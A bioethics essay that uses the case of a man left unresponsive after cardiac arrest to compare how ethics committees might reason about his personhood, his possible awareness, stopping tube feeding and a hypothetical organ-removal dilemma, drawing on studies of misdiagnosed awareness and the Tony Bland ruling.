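Imagine a man of 50 whose heart stopped for twenty minutes last winter. He has not responded to anyone since, though he breathes without a machine and sometimes opens his eyes. He gets his food through a tube. His wife thinks he would want the hospital to stop feeding him, his brother disagrees, and he left no written instructions. The hospital's ethics committee has to advise the doctors.

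If the committee drops the categories, it will ask what he can feel, whether he might recover, what he would have wanted and how each choice would affect his family. What he can feel is less certain than the diagnosis suggests. In a note to *The End of Personhood*, Blumenthal-Barby says that doctors have been wrong in about 40% of cases when they thought a patient was not conscious. That figure is similar to the result of a 2009 study by Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues, who used a standardised test on 44 patients whose medical teams considered them vegetative and found signs of awareness in 18. A committee should not apply that rate to a patient who has already had the standardised test several times. But in 2024 Yelena Bodien and her colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients who made no visible response to commands did respond in brain scans or recordings of electrical activity.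 A finding of "no detectable awareness" therefore depends partly on the hospital's equipment.

The committee should recommend pain relief even if the chance that he is aware is small, because it is cheap and can do him little harm. What awareness would imply about feeding him is much less clear, because if he is conscious and unable to move or speak, he may badly want to live or to die. The committee would learn more about this from his wife and brother than from a general principle about conscious beings.

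Now suppose the committee could be certain that he will never feel anything again. On DeGrazia and Millum's view, he would have no interests and so no moral status. The committee would still have reasons to consider his earlier wishes and his family. Blumenthal-Barby mentions respect for families as one of them. If his wife is right about what he wanted, the committee would probably advise the doctors to stop.

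A committee that wanted to revise the category would first have to decide what "person" should mean. Under Kramer's definition, it would still have to ask whether the man is sentient. It might prefer a definition that covered anyone who had ever been conscious, because the word should protect patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Either way, the hospital should choose the definition before the meeting, in consultation with disabled people and patients' families. If the committee chose it at the meeting and the ward was short of beds, the members would know which definition would free one.

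A committee that keeps the category of person has to know which version it is keeping. On the account that goes back to Locke and Kant, the man is not a person if his awareness is gone for good. Matthews would use that account to explain why somebody else must now decide for him, but would not mention it to the man's wife. Legally, though, he is still fully a person. A committee using the legal version would ask what he would have chosen or what is in his best interests, depending on the country. Treating him as a person doesn't commit it to feeding him indefinitely. In 1993 the House of Lords considered the case of Tony Bland, a young man who had been in a vegetative state since the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989. The judges did not doubt that he was a living person with rights, but they allowed his doctors to stop feeding him because continuing did him no good.

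Floris and Timmer's argument matters more for a patient in the next bed who sometimes follows a visitor with her eyes. If full moral status begins at some level of mental capacity, she may be just below that level and a man who can squeeze a hand when asked may be just above it. On the moderate discontinuity view, the committee should not give her interests much less weight than his. This reasoning doesn't extend to the man who feels nothing, because he would be well below any plausible threshold.

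All three committees could therefore agree to test him again, treat possible pain and stop feeding him if that is what he wanted. They disagree more sharply about what others may do to him. Suppose that he will certainly never be conscious again, that he has no relatives, and that nobody knows what he wanted. Four other patients will die without his heart, liver and kidneys, and removing them would kill him. A committee that considers only interests will find that the four patients have a great deal at stake and that he has no present interests. It can still object that future patients would be afraid to go into hospital, but that is a reason to protect those patients rather than him. A committee that keeps equal rights for every living human being can say that killing him would violate his rights, whatever the others stand to gain. Kramer's definition would give him no protection, while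 a definition that included everyone who had ever been conscious would protect him as a person.
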